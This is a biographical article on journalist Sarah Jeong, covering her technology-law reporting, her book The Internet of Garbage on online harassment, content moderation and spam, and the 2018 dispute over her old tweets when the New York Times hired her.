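# Sarah Jeong: from Harvard Law School to technology journalism and The Verge

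## From Harvard Law School to technology reporting, 2014–2018

Sarah Jeong is an American journalist with a law degree who writes about technology law, online harassment and internet culture. She is a features editor at The Verge, a technology news site. She wrote *The Internet of Garbage* (2015), a book on online harassment, and sat on the New York Times editorial board from 2018 to 2019.

Much of Jeong's work concerns platforms, services such as Twitter, Reddit or Facebook that publish what their users post. A platform's decisions about which posts and accounts to remove, hide, limit or leave alone are called content moderation. Many of the hardest decisions involve online harassment, the repeated or mass abuse of a person over the internet, from insults to threats. Harassers also use doxing, publishing someone's home address or other private details so that others can reach or frighten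 them. Gamergate, a harassment campaign against women in and around the video game industry, made these terms familiar well beyond the internet. It began in August 2014, a few months after Jeong finished law school.

### Legal training

Jeong was born in South Korea in 1988 and moved to the United States with her parents at the age of three. She studied philosophy at the University of California, Berkeley, and graduated from Harvard Law School in 2014. According to her website, she edited the Harvard Journal of Law & Gender as a law student and worked at the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the Berkman Center for Internet & Society.

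The journal is a student-run academic review covering subjects such as sex discrimination, sexual violence and family law. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) is a San Francisco nonprofit that litigates and campaigns over free speech, privacy and copyright online, often on behalf of people whose posts a company or government wants removed. The Berkman Center, since renamed the Berkman Klein Center, is a Harvard research institute whose scholars study questions such as who should be legally liable for what users post and how far the law should protect anonymity.

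Copyright was a natural place for a lawyer with these interests to start, because in the early 2010s it was one of the few areas where an American platform had a strong legal reason to take a post down. Section 230, a 1996 US statute, shields platforms from most lawsuits over their users' posts, but not from copyright claims. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 (DMCA) covers those, and under it platforms remove material when a copyright owner sends a notice.

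### A newsletter and a drug trial

From 2014 to 2015, Jeong and Parker Higgins, an activist at EFF, published 5 Useful Articles, an email newsletter about copyright and the internet. The title is a pun on a term from US copyright law. A "useful article" is a functional object, such as a chair or a lamp, and copyright does not protect the parts of its design that make it work. Albert (2014), in *Guest Editing Five Useful Articles*, counted it among the six most popular newsletters on TinyLetter. Albert was a friend of Higgins and had just co-edited an issue, so the ranking is hardly neutral, but the newsletter clearly had readers outside the legal profession.

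Jeong then turned from copyright to a criminal trial, covering the Silk Road case for Forbes in 2015, according to radio station KCRW's guest biography, *Sarah Jeong*. Silk Road was a hidden website for buying and selling illegal drugs and other contraband. More than 100,000 people used it between January 2011 and October 2013, trading over $200 million worth of goods, according to the US Drug Enforcement Administration's announcement, *Ross Ulbricht, A/k/a “Dread Pirate Roberts,” Sentenced In Manhattan Federal Court* (2015). After a four-week trial, a jury convicted the site's founder, Ross Ulbricht, on all seven charges. Snyder (2015) reported the verdict on February 4 in *Silk Road founder convicted, faces life in prison*, and the judge sentenced Ulbricht to life in prison in May.

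A reporter at that trial had to explain bitcoin, the currency Silk Road's customers used. Every bitcoin payment is recorded in a public ledger, the blockchain. The currency looks anonymous because the ledger lists addresses instead of names, but anyone who learns which addresses belong to a suspect can trace payments to and from them. "Blockchain snitched on them," Jeong told a Portland technology conference in 2019, as reported in Willamette Week's *New York Times Tech Writer Sarah Jeong Describes Covering the Trial* (2019). She also told the audience that she received her first death threat over an article on bitcoin. According to her account in Willamette Week's other report on the talk, FBI agents caught Ulbricht in a San Francisco public library with the laptop he had used to run the business.

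The trial gave Jeong a second subject to lecture on. In August 2015 EFF (2015) hosted a talk on her new book that also covered Silk Road and Garcia v. Google, a case in which an actor tried to use copyright to get a film removed from YouTube. The Online News Association scheduled her for two sessions at that year's conference, one on the dark net on Thursday afternoon and a keynote on online harassment the next morning. In November she returned to the Berkman Center, where she had worked, for *Radio Berkman 232*, a podcast episode about how courts handle cases centred on technology.

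### Motherboard

By then Jeong was writing for Motherboard, Vice's technology site, where she became a contributing editor. XOXO's *Sarah Jeong* (2016), her speaker biography for the festival, lists that title. In *Internet Law Is a Garbage Fire, Let's Watch It Burn Together*, Jeong (2015) described the San Francisco Bay Area as "both mundane and bizarre", the place all the internet's wires lead back to, and asked readers to send in stories from there.

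One such story was a September 2015 ruling by a federal appeals court in San Francisco. In 2007, Stephanie Lenz had posted a 29-second YouTube video of her toddler bouncing to a barely audible Prince song. Universal Music had it taken down under the DMCA for about six weeks. Represented for free by EFF, Lenz sued under Section 512(f) of the DMCA, which lets people recover damages from someone who knowingly misrepresents a video as infringing. Her case relied on fair use, which allows some copying without permission, depending on four factors that include the purpose of the copying and its effect on the market. The appeals court held that copyright owners must consider fair use before they send a takedown notice and may owe damages if they do not, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's summary, *The Dancing Baby Grooves to Mixed Victory* (2015).

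Motherboard's *Fair Use vs. Algorithms* was less optimistic about this apparent win for Lenz, because the court required only a sincere belief, however poorly reasoned. To collect damages, Lenz would have to prove that Universal had acted in bad faith, and even with a video of a dancing baby, that question needed a jury. The court had also written favorably about software that sends notices automatically, for instance when it finds nearly all of a song in a video. But a video can contain a whole song and still be fair use, and the dissenting judge pointed out that nobody had shown the software could weigh the four fair use factors. Jeong discussed the ruling on the radio the next day, in KCRW's *Dancing Baby Lawsuit*. The concern about software proved to have some merit. In March 2016 the court revisited its opinion, and Currier (2016), in *9th Circuit revisits Dancing Baby copyright case*,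 reposted an Ars Technica headline that read "No fair use via algorithm".

In January 2016 Jeong, who had written a book about online harassment, became a target of it. After watching people attack women and Black Lives Matter advocates online, she posted a tweet that caricatured supporters of the presidential candidate Bernie Sanders as "Bernie Bros". The abuse that followed went on for weeks and included rape threats. Jeong made her Twitter account private and took unpaid leave from Motherboard. Andy Greenberg told the story in Wired that September, in an article on Google's plans to use AI against trolls. Jeong lost income and, for a time, a public voice, although nobody had removed anything she wrote.

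She was back at work by the spring. Her articles for Vice from those months, most of which begin with a legal document, included pieces on the Justice Department's fight with Apple over a locked iPhone, how to build a Twitter bot that isn't racist, and the sentencing of a journalist for helping hackers.

### From a ruling to a story

Vice's *A Federal Judge Compared Uber to Silk Road* is an example of Jeong's reporting on court documents. It covers Rakoff (2016), a 27-page opinion in the antitrust case *Meyer v. Kalanick*. The opinion denied a request by Travis Kalanick, then Uber's chief executive, to dismiss the case.

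Jeong opens with a judge's insulting comparison of Uber to Silk Road, which came amid a run of bad press for the company. Her second paragraph describes something the reader has probably experienced, leaving a concert in the middle of the night with thousands of other people and finding that an Uber home costs $200. She says Uber is being sued for that. She then gives the legal claim, that Kalanick and the drivers formed a price-fixing conspiracy in violation of Section 1 of the Sherman Act, followed by the oddest-sounding parts of the customers' evidence. The customers argued that Uber's get-togethers for drivers were occasions to enforce the conspiracy, and that drivers who had each accepted the app's terms of service had in effect agreed with one another.

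Jeong then asks, as a reader might, how people who merely use the same app can be conspiring. Uber's lawyers had argued roughly the same thing, so her question introduces the central legal issue without using the term for it, "horizontal conspiracy", which means an agreement between competitors. The term matters because Section 1 punishes agreements, and a company that sets its own prices alone has not made one. Judge Jed Rakoff answered the objection by comparing Uber to Silk Road. Prosecutors had charged Ulbricht with running a single conspiracy that included every drug vendor on Silk Road, though the vendors were scattered strangers. Rakoff reasoned that Uber's app could likewise be a marketplace through which Kalanick organised the drivers. Jeong summarises this as meaning that Uber might be a conspiracy as well as a platform, and ends with an order to have the case ready for trial by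 November 1, 2016.

When a defendant asks for a dismissal at this stage, the judge must treat the plaintiffs' factual claims as true and decide only whether they would amount to a violation, so Rakoff had not found that anyone fixed prices. Jeong correctly qualifies her account with a "might" and says that the lawsuit merely survived, but she does not explain the rule. A hurried reader who remembers only the headline, or her nickname "the Dread Pirate Travis Kalanick", could easily think that Uber had lost. She acknowledges that the Silk Road case was one of many the judge cited.

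*NRA Complaint Takes Down 38,000 Websites*, a breaking story for Motherboard in June 2016, had fewer jokes and more explanation of mechanics. It concerned a parody by the Yes Men, a group of activist pranksters, who had announced a fake National Rifle Association programme to give guns to the poor. Their website ran on Surge, a publishing service that rented its computers from DigitalOcean and used Cloudflare to deliver its pages. The NRA complained to Cloudflare, which passed the complaint to DigitalOcean, and DigitalOcean switched off Surge with all 38,000 sites on it. But the Yes Men's video stayed up on YouTube.

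Jeong explained that YouTube had spent a decade building a staff to handle such disputes. The complaint was also probably a trademark claim rather than a DMCA notice. The DMCA has faults, but it gives companies a known procedure, while an inexperienced company that receives a frightening letter based on some other law has to improvise. DigitalOcean gave a different account in a statement that Jeong added to the article, saying that it had allowed five days and sent several reminders, and that service was back within two hours. If so, "panic" is too strong a word. Her larger point still stands, because a complaint about one website took thousands of unrelated ones offline, and the decision came from a company that most of their readers had never heard of.

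Jeong was a Poynter Fellow in Journalism at Yale in 2016, and Forbes named her to its 30 Under 30 list for media in 2017.

### The Verge, 2017–2018

Jeong covered Oracle's lawsuit against Google, the longest-running story on her beat, for both Motherboard and The Verge. Oracle had sued Google for copying parts of the Java programming language into Android, particularly its APIs, the named commands through which one program calls on another. Jeong covered the 2016 trial for Motherboard and complained that the people deciding the case didn't know what an API was, though everyone affected by it did. The jury found that Google had made fair use of the APIs, a verdict that saved the company $9 billion, according to Motherboard's headline. In October 2017, she profiled the judge, William Alsup, who writes code, for The Verge. *The Judge's Code* (Jeong, 2017) begins with a 2012 hearing over rangeCheck,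 a nine-line function in a case where Oracle had tested 15 million lines.

The Verge dates this first stint, as a senior writer, to 2017–2018. The job let her write about platforms even where no court was involved. In April 2018 she published an article about trying and failing to leave Facebook, and Boing Boing's *Why you couldn't quit Facebook* (2018) reproduces a long extract. She argues that Facebook took over much of the labour of keeping in touch. Earlier generations kept address books, phoned relatives, posted newspaper clippings to friends and wrote cards for every holiday, and people who did less of this had fewer connections. Hardly anyone had counted this as work, so few could say what Facebook was for. Boing Boing's blogger added that quitting also makes work for friends and relatives, who may or may not do it. Jeong's argument explains why people stay better than habit or weak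 will does, but it rests on one person's experience and would apply less to someone whose friends had mostly moved elsewhere.

Three months later, Jeong published *Bad romance*, the article that best combines her legal and internet reporting. It opens in a Manhattan courtroom in June 2018, where a federal judge is examining the covers of *Her Cocky Doctors* and *Her Cocky Firefighters*. Faleena Hopkins, a self-published romance author, had registered the word "cocky" as a trademark and was suing another author, Tara Crescent, for using it. Jeong explains that an author generally cannot register the title of a single book but can register the name of a series, and that a word that merely describes the contents gets weak protection. The judge refused to block Crescent's titles for the time being, and the parties soon settled.

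She uses the lawsuit to introduce Kindle Unlimited, Amazon's subscription library. Readers paid $9.99 a month, and Amazon divided a pool of about $20 million a month among the authors. At first it paid a flat fee for each book borrowed, so some people published eight-page pamphlets. When Amazon switched to paying by the page read, books grew to the 3,000-page maximum. Some authors padded them with ghostwritten text. Others repackaged old material and promised something new at the end, such as a novella, to get readers to the last page. An author earned almost $14 when someone read such a book in full, a little under half a cent a page. Since all authors were paid from the same pool, each padded book left less for the others. After Amazon banned deceptive padding that June, thick volumes labelled "compilation" or "box set" soon appeared among the top romance titles.

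Jeong drew on court exhibits, interviews with named authors, and screenshots from a private chat group supplied by an anonymous member. She is careful not to overstate what this evidence shows. Some authors placed a link at the front of a book that jumped to the back, hoping that Amazon would count every page in between as read, but she writes that it is unclear whether this worked. Amazon told her that its page counts ignored big fonts and wide spacing. Axios' *What we're reading* (2018) was less careful, stating that Amazon's terms allowed the tactics it listed, whereas Jeong had written only that much of the alleged conduct was within them.

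She also sees some merit in Hopkins's position, though much of the romance world was mocking Hopkins by then. A search for Hopkins's name on Amazon brought up Crescent's book by the third page of results. Crescent had never meant to trade on Hopkins's name, but Amazon's search engine had linked the two authors, and trademark law exists to prevent roughly that sort of confusion. The article ran in mid-July 2018. About two weeks later, the New York Times announced that Jeong would join its editorial board, the group of opinion writers who produce the paper's unsigned editorials.

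## What The Internet of Garbage argues about online harassment

Forbes published *The Internet of Garbage* as a short e-book in 2015, about a year after Gamergate began. Jeong argues that platforms treat harassment as a stream of bad posts to delete, when they should treat it as something people do to one another over time, which a website's design can make easier or harder. She draws on two earlier fights against unwanted material online, over spam and over pirated music and films.

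Jeong uses "garbage" to mean undesirable content, which varies from site to site. It may be malware, a threat, or a post that is merely off topic. Even the most permissive sites ban some content. 4chan, a message board with a reputation for allowing anything, forbade doxing and organised raids on other sites, and Silk Road did not let its vendors list guns. If every site bans some content, a platform cannot justify ignoring harassment by saying that it never judges what users post.

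A category that includes both malware and rape threats is little help in deciding what to do about either, and Jeong recognizes this. In early chat rooms, "spam" meant almost any annoying repetition, and the word later narrowed to mean junk that machines send in bulk. She thinks "harassment" is still vague in the way "spam" once was, and she spends the next part of the book trying to make it more precise.

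### Behaviour and content

Jeong begins with cases that newspapers had covered. In 2013 Caroline Criado-Perez campaigned successfully for a woman to appear on an English banknote, and by her count she then received 50 abusive tweets an hour. Two of the senders went to prison. Kathy Sierra, a technology blogger, received similar threats in 2007. Then someone published her address and Social Security number, and she moved across the country. The New York Times's first article on Sierra focused on the threats and said little about how they had upended her life. Jeong thinks the press prefers stories about anonymous strangers who send vile messages to blameless women, and so misses harassers the target knows and targets the public finds less sympathetic.

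She also argues that harassment falls disproportionately on women. The surveys and case files she cites put women at between 60 and 74 percent of victims, but most depend on people reporting what happened to them. Jeong acknowledges that teenagers who call bullying "drama" may not report it as cyberbullying, and that people who distrust the police will not appear in police files. A 2006 experiment avoided this problem by placing silent bots in chat rooms. Bots with female names received 25 times as many malicious private messages as those with male names. Jeong has less evidence on race and asks for more research. One example she gives is Jamie Golden Nesbitt, a black writer who changed her Twitter picture to one of a white man and immediately noticed a difference in the abuse she received.

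Jeong's taxonomy classifies the same incidents by their content, the harasser's effort and the harm done. Content ranges from insults and slurs to explicit threats. In between are messages that are meant to frighten but let the sender deny it, such as a picture of a burning cross sent to an African American. Some harassers send one nasty message and move on, while others hound a target alone for months. An "orchestrator" recruits a crowd of people who would otherwise have no interest in the target. The harm may be emotional, economic (losing a job, for instance) or personal. Personal harm includes doxing, assault and "swatting", a false emergency call that sends armed police to someone's home.

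Jeong considers behaviour a more useful guide to harassment than content. A woman might say that someone called her a bitch on a blog, or that someone has blogged about hating her every day for three months. Both statements can describe the same situation. Moderators usually see only one post, because platforms have them work through abuse reports quickly and one at a time, so they miss what makes the situation frightening.

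Jeong also uses the taxonomy to divide responsibility between the law and platforms. She wants the law to deal with explicit threats, personal harm and some economic harm, and platforms to design their services so that the rest is harder to do and easier to avoid. She says her proposals will not fully solve the worst cases. Doxing, for example, often starts with an address from a data broker, a company that sells personal information, so combating it requires privacy law as well as moderation. She opposes unmasking users because anonymity also protects people from harassers.

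### What copyright taught

Jeong's account of how platforms came to rely on deletion starts with the DMCA. A copyright owner who finds an unauthorised copy online sends the platform a notice that identifies the work and the copy and states a good-faith belief that the use is unlawful. No judge has to review the notice before the platform removes the copy. If the removal is prompt, the platform stays in a "safe harbor", meaning the owner cannot collect damages from it for the user's infringement. If the user sends a counter-notice, the platform restores the material after 10 to 14 business days unless the owner sues.

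Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act leaves people with few ways other than copyright claims to force a removal. In Jeong's example, if someone tweets a libel about the Church of Scientology, the church can sue the author but not Twitter. Congress wrote the section after a court held Prodigy, an early online service, responsible for a user's post about a brokerage firm. Prodigy received 60,000 posts a day and could not check them all, but the court treated it as answerable for everything on its boards because it enforced some rules there. A service that moderated nothing would have been safer, and Section 230 removed that penalty for moderating. Because the section makes an exception for copyright, people who want something deleted for other reasons have a motive to present their complaint as a copyright claim.

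Cindy Lee Garcia earned $500 for a small part in what she believed was an adventure film set in ancient Arabia. The director dubbed over her lines and used the footage in *Innocence of Muslims*, a film attacking Islam. She appears in it for five seconds. In September 2012, an Arabic version of the trailer on YouTube set off violent protests across the Middle East. An Egyptian cleric issued a fatwa against everyone involved in the film, and Garcia received death threats.

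Garcia sent YouTube takedown requests under the DMCA, but YouTube refused them because she did not own the film. A state court also declined to order the film's removal based on her other claims, including defamation. Public Citizen, a consumer group that took part in the litigation, explains in its case summary, *Garcia v. Google*, that Google was immune from such state-law claims. Garcia then asked a federal court to order the film's removal, arguing that she held a separate copyright in her own five-second performance.

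The trial judge refused, but in February 2014 three judges of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, reversed that decision by two votes to one. They gave Google 24 hours to remove every copy and forbade it to reveal that the order existed. They later allowed versions without Garcia, but the film stayed off YouTube. In May 2015 a larger panel of the same court lifted the order by ten votes to one. Judge Margaret McKeown wrote the majority opinion and later explained it in a lecture. McKeown (2016) said in *Censorship in the Guise of Authorship* that Garcia was not the author of her performance, because the filmmaker had recorded it. She said Garcia's theory would have split a film into thousands of copyrights, one for each person in a crowd scene. She also said copyright was the wrong remedy for death threats, because it exists to encourage new work. Judge Stephen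 Reinhardt agreed with the result but objected to the delay. He wrote in a dissent attached to the Ninth Circuit's *Cindy Garcia v. Google, Inc* (2015), an order issued the same day, that the court had let an unconstitutional ban stand for fifteen months.

Jeong sympathises with Garcia but thinks the 2014 decision in her favour was wrong, and focuses mostly on what happened afterwards. Copies of the film kept turning up, and Garcia's lawyer asked for $127.8 million in penalties, or $150,000 for each of 852 YouTube channels allegedly still showing it. Jeong writes that Garcia had become indistinguishable from a "copyright troll", someone who abuses copyright law for profit. No court could have removed every copy, and by then the world already knew that Garcia was in the film. But Jeong accepts that removing some copies might have made her safer, so the case is better evidence against using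 copyright to get material deleted than against deletion itself.

Her other example is Reddit, where users gathered in a forum in September 2014 to share nude photographs that hackers had stolen from celebrities. When Reddit finally closed the forum, it cited DMCA notices, though it could have cited the women's privacy, its own rule against posting personal information, or the probable crime behind the pictures. Jeong says that Reddit and Garcia both turned a hate crime into a copyright crime. McKeown also describes Garcia's lawsuit as one of many in which people used copyright to stop personal attacks.

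Jeong concludes that the record and film industries had taught the public to think of policing the internet as finding files, removing them and unmasking whoever posted them. This method had not worked even for music, as people went on downloading songs although courts could award up to $150,000 for each one. She writes that deletion "isn't victory, liberation, or freedom from fear". She shows convincingly that victims and at least one platform turned to copyright, but offers less evidence that copyright is why platforms neglected design. Elsewhere in the book she gives a simpler explanation, that platforms judge posts one by one because they receive too many reports to do much else.

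She is also wary of rewriting Section 230. The legal scholar Danielle Citron proposed a narrow exception for sites devoted to "revenge porn", nude pictures posted without the subject's consent. Jeong replies that operators of such sites were already breaking other laws, for instance by hacking email accounts or charging victims to remove pictures. A broader exception could endanger ordinary sites, and legislators tend to attach unrelated measures to bills that protect women and children. She notes that a Canadian cyberbullying bill included provisions on stealing cable television.

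Ten years later Congress applied notice and removal to intimate images. The Take It Down Act of May 2025 makes it a crime to publish such images without consent, including realistic AI-generated ones. Since May 19, 2026, platforms have had to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. This addresses one of Jeong's complaints, because a victim no longer needs to own the copyright in a picture to have it taken down. Her other complaints still apply. The process starts only after someone has posted the image, and copies can reappear elsewhere. The Act also protects platforms that remove lawful material in good faith and gives the person who posted it no way to file a counter-notice, so a platform in doubt has good reason to delete. Still, deletion helps more with intimate images than with a campaign of insults, because much of the harm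 comes from other people seeing the picture.

### Free speech on a private platform

In 2012 a Twitter executive called the company "the free speech wing of the free speech party", and Reddit's chief executive compared his site to a government that restrains itself. Jeong notes that the First Amendment restricts only actual governments, so Facebook could ban rape jokes even though Congress could not.

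Jeong still thinks platforms should take free speech into account. People use a social network because their friends are on it, so anyone who leaves without them loses touch. She compares a platform to the only mall or church in a small town, where people have to go to meet their neighbours. A company in that position can influence what the public talks about, even by accident. In 2014 the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci noticed that Twitter was full of posts about the protests in Ferguson, Missouri, while Facebook showed almost none. Jeong suspects Facebook's algorithm was the cause but allows that people may use the two services differently.

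Jeong argues that harassment also silences people, so a platform does not protect speech by leaving abuse alone. She says that Reddit's version of free speech mostly saved it money. Unpaid volunteers ran its forums and had almost complete power over them, and some banned all links to the news site Gawker after one of its reporters named a notorious Reddit user. Jeong wants large platforms to make room for everyone, including people whom abuse would otherwise drive out. She is less clear about who should decide when two groups accuse each other of harassment, although she describes this happening in Gamergate.

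### How far the comparison with spam goes

Jeong finds a more hopeful precedent in email. About 69 percent of email was spam in 2013, but most people rarely had to think about it. Much of her account of how this happened comes from Mike Hearn, a former engineer on Gmail's abuse team.

Early spam filters blocked messages that contained particular words. One that looked for "Viagra" also caught the mail of an Italian woman named Olivia Gradina, because her name contains those letters in sequence. Later filters learned from large numbers of old messages which combinations of words were typical of spam, and spammers responded with nonsense poetry. Gmail then began to score each sending domain's reputation out of 100, partly by counting how often people pressed "Report Spam" or "Not Spam". Spammers next tried to open accounts in bulk or hijack existing ones, which Google made harder with measures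 such as a code sent by text message. Volunteers and organisations like Spamhaus also helped fight spam. By one estimate that Jeong cites, spam cost American companies and consumers almost $20 billion a year, while spammers worldwide took in only about $200 million.

Jeong compares harassment to spam in several ways. A large harassment campaign fills a person's inbox until it is useless, much as spam does. An orchestrator with a crowd of followers resembles a spammer with a network of hijacked computers, and the followers sometimes paste in messages that someone else wrote. Some defences against spam also apply to harassment. Twitter users had built tools for sharing lists of accounts to block, and Jeong likens one, Block Together, to Spamhaus. Such tools hide messages only from people who choose to use them, and the sender can keep posting.

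Jeong writes in *The Internet of Garbage* that applying anti-spam technology directly to harassment "wouldn't really work", though summaries of the book sometimes present it as proposing this. Harassers have different motives from spammers, operate on a smaller scale and use different systems. She recommends tackling harassment with the kind of money, research and engineering that companies put into fighting spam, and borrowing the idea that code can reduce garbage before a moderator has to delete it.

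Jeong is cautious partly because filters can block legitimate speech. Spam filters had repeatedly blocked action alerts from the activist group MoveOn, although the recipients had signed up for them, and she expects political speech to be even harder for a harassment filter to classify. Context also makes harassment harder to detect. A sender's reputation is a good indicator of whether an email is spam, but a mild message may be harassment only because it is the hundredth that day. She therefore thinks most of the blocking tools are too imprecise for a platform to impose on everyone. One blocked accounts that seemed to belong to Gamergate supporters, and people blocked by mistake had to appeal.

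In 2014 Jeong reported on what appeared to be a crude filter of this kind. White supremacists were attacking a British politician of Jewish origin, and Twitter seemed to be blocking replies to her that contained certain slurs. The attackers urged one another on and recommended adding asterisks or posting pictures of the words. Jeong nevertheless predicts that the contest between harassers and filters will never grow as large as the one over spam, because nobody profits from harassment and a message too garbled to understand cannot hurt anyone. She is probably right about the scale, but readers can still understand a slur with an asterisk in it.

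### Designing against harassment

Most of the remedies in the Forbes edition are small changes to what users see or can do. Twitter could show a pop-up asking users whether they really want to send a fifth unanswered tweet within an hour to someone who does not follow them. A person under attack could press a "panic button" that hid messages from strangers while staff investigated. In 2014 the women's site Jezebel complained that anonymous commenters kept posting animated images of rape. Its owner, Gawker Media, would not end anonymous comments because it wanted to protect whistleblowers. Jeong endorses the obvious compromise of letting anonymous accounts post text but not animations.

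Jeong also wants moderators to have more options, such as hiding a post, lowering its ranking or editing out a home address while leaving the rest. Her best evidence comes from the online game *League of Legends*, whose publisher, Riot Games, turned chat between opponents off by default. A week later, negative chat had fallen by more than 30 percent and positive chat had risen by nearly 35 percent. Riot also let players vote on reports of bad behaviour, and its staff unanimously agreed with the verdicts in nearly 80 percent of the cases they checked. The figures are encouraging, but they come from the company, and the chat comparison covers only a short period. The chat result also may not apply to Twitter, because a game can do without chat between opponents, whereas Twitter consists mostly of strangers talking to one another.

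Jeong argues that the people who handle abuse should have a say in engineering decisions. In 2013 Twitter changed its "block" button so that a blocked person could still follow and retweet whoever had blocked them. Its safety team had warned that the change would make abuse worse, and after a public outcry Twitter reversed it within 12 hours. She ends the book with a choice between expert moderators who work alongside engineers and badly paid contractors who click through complaints.

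Jeong presented this argument at Harvard on October 27, 2015. The abstract in the Berkman Center's *The Internet of Garbage* (2015) mentioned "lessons and caveats" from the history of spam. According to The Harvard Crimson, she said it had upset her to see people frame the debate as free speech versus women, and told the audience, "Garbage is a speech issue, but we still take out the garbage." She also called for "compassionate" interfaces.

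### Reception and the 2018 edition

Technology and culture sites mostly welcomed the book. Techdirt founder Mike Masnick recommended it in August 2015 as more nuanced than its title suggested, and warned only that readers probably would not agree with all of it. He had a prior connection to Jeong, who had spoken at an event run by his think tank. An anonymous commenter below the article objected more sharply that a person typing a comment is nothing like an automated advertisement. Jeong concedes much of this in the book, but the objection identifies the weakest part of the comparison. Maddy Myers praised Jeong's approach in *Sarah Jeong’s The Internet of Garbage Takes Cyber Crime Seriously*, published by The Mary Sue, but she had bought the book only that day and drew mainly on an interview Jeong had given.

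In August 2018, a few weeks after the dispute over Jeong's old tweets, The Verge reissued the out-of-print book as a free e-book, *The Internet of Garbage 1.5*. The editor-in-chief, Nilay Patel, called it an interim edition because Jeong had long planned an expanded second one. In his introduction, which beSpacific's *The Internet of Garbage* reproduces, he says that in her new preface Jeong looks back on the original as the work of an optimist. Jeong now believed that Gamergate's tactics had "overtaken our national political and cultural conversations", and she wrote that "we are all victims of fraud in the marketplace of ideas".

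This diagnosis is darker than the one Jeong gave in 2015, when she described harassment partly as a fault that made products unusable and hoped companies would fix it for the sake of their own business. Fraud is harder to design away because it can attract users instead of driving them off. Boing Boing's *Copyright law a poor shield against online harassment* also described everything as having become worse since the first edition. In April 2019, Jeong said in Willamette Week's *Sarah Jeong Is Watching the Web From Portland* that the internet had become "a scammer's paradise" for both intellectual and economic scams.

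## The New York Times appointment and the dispute over old tweets, 2018–2019

On August 1, 2018, the New York Times announced that Jeong would join its editorial board in September as lead writer on technology. The board writes editorials that give the Times's own opinion, and it works separately from the news reporters. In the announcement, which Talking Biz News published in full, James Bennet, who ran the opinion pages, listed questions he expected Jeong to answer, including what would happen if everyone deleted Facebook, whether monkeys can sue over copyright, and what "#cockygate" was. Jeong had just covered #cockygate, a trademark fight among romance authors. She would work from Portland, Oregon, with Susan Fowler Rigetti, the incoming editor for technology op-eds (signed opinion articles), and Kara Swisher, a new contributor.

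### The first days

Critics began passing around Jeong's old tweets about white people almost immediately. The Washington Times (2018) dates the first criticism to the Wednesday of the announcement. In Fortune's *Did the New York Times Hire a Racist?*, Roberts (2018) traces the uproar to Thursday, August 2, when a Twitter account called Human Garbage posted a screenshot of several of the tweets without showing what had prompted them. Twitchy, a conservative site that compiles tweets, published many of them with comments from well-known conservatives. The Daily Caller and the Gateway Pundit followed, the actor James Woods shared the tweets with his 1.64 million followers, and Fox News covered the story in prime time.

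In July 2014, Jeong tweeted about "how much joy I get out of being cruel to old white men". That December, she asked in another tweet whether white people burn faster in the sun and are therefore "only fit to live underground like groveling goblins". A third tweet used the hashtag #CancelWhitePeople. Associated Press' *NY Times stands by new hire Sarah Jeong over Twitter furor* dates the tweets to 2013 and 2014, while The Economist's *Can white people experience racism?* gives a range of August 2013 to November 2015. Most of the quoted tweets came from 2014.

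The Times, Jeong and The Verge's editors all responded that Thursday. The Times said it had reviewed Jeong's social media history before hiring her and had discussed it with her. It said she had received frequent abuse as a young Asian woman and had responded for a time "by imitating the rhetoric of her harassers". The paper said this had "only served to feed the vitriol" on social media, that she regretted it, and that the Times did not condone it.

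Jeong called the tweets "counter-trolling" and gave examples of what people had sent her, including an anti-Asian slur and a threat to punch her in the face. She said she had intended the tweets as satire for the people harassing her, not for a general audience. She said she deeply regretted mimicking her harassers' language, could see how hurtful the tweets were out of context, and would not do it again.

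The Verge, which still employed Jeong, expressed no regret. In *Newsrooms must stand up to targeted campaigns of harassment*, the site's editors called the backlash "dishonest and outrageous" and refused to debate the tweets with people they considered trolls.

### Whether the tweets were racist

Many of Jeong's critics replaced "white" with "black" or "Jewish" in her tweets and asked whether the Times would have kept a writer who had tweeted the result. The Economist thought the paper would never have offered such a person the job. Bret Stephens, a conservative Times columnist, also called many of the tweets racist in a column on August 9. He argued that the standard for racism has to be objective, because conservatives will ignore the charge if liberals alone decide whom it applies to. Why Evolution Is True's *NY Times columnist defends the hiring of racist Sarah Jeong* (2018) quotes his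 column at length.

Nolan Cabrera, a University of Arizona professor who studies white students' racial attitudes, called the substitution test "a complete false equivalence" in a Washington Post report republished by the NZ Herald. He argued that racism is a system of power, not just prejudice. He said that American governments had passed laws such as the Chinese Exclusion Act against other groups, and that no minority had ever been in a position to oppress white people in that way.

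Some people who called the tweets racist accepted much of this. David French wrote in National Review that white Americans had no realistic prospect of suffering what black Americans had suffered. But he objected that contempt for white people makes it harder to unite the country despite that history, and is sometimes unjust to individuals. The Economist considered racism against white people rare and almost always less harmful, but thought it wrong to belittle people for their skin colour and warned that white supremacists use such remarks as propaganda.

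The two sides were partly arguing about what a word meant. Cabrera's definition explains why an insult to white people lacks the force of one backed by centuries of discrimination, but someone can accept it and still think the tweets were nasty. A columnist who had received racial slurs and death threats took roughly this view in Nieman Reports' *Sarah Jeong and the Need for Newsrooms to Stand Up*. The columnist found some of the tweets "purposefully demeaning", even allowing for satire, and thought journalists should not answer trolls in kind, however unfair that is to those who get the most abuse.

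### Whether they were satire

Jeong's defenders explained the tweets in different ways. Woolf (2018) argued in *The attack on Sarah Jeong reveals less about her tweets* that Jeong had mirrored her attackers' language to weaken its effect. In the anonymous forums that technology journalists cover, people use slurs partly to keep outsiders away, and reporters can pick up the style. John Bergmayer, a lawyer who knew Jeong, told Roberts that her friends understood the tweets as hyperbole, much like jokes about banning men. His defence differs somewhat from Woolf's, since a joke among friends need not be a response to abuse.

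Writing in New York magazine on August 3, Andrew Sullivan rejected the explanation that the tweets were satire, arguing that someone who wants to troll a troll replies to the troll directly. Quillette's *Nobody Should Listen to Twitter Mobs* also reported the critics' point that the tweets were not direct replies to harassment, and The Economist wrote that more than two years of them made the explanation harder to believe. The length of time proves little, because harassment can also go on for years. The lack of replies is a better objection, because a tweet addressed to nobody in particular reaches people who have never seen the abuse it is supposed to imitate.

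But the goblin tweet, which Sullivan cited in 2018 as describing a whole race as subhuman, was a parody of Sullivan himself. According to Salon's *Andrew Sullivan plays himself, proves “racist” tweets by New York Times hire*, the historian Angus Johnston noticed that Jeong had posted it a day after Sullivan published a blog post on race and IQ. As editor of The New Republic in 1994, Sullivan had printed excerpts from *The Bell Curve*, which partly attributes racial inequality in the United States to differences in IQ. In the post, he defended that decision on the grounds that people should be free to examine anything. Jeong's tweet applied the same sort of reasoning to white people and sunburn.

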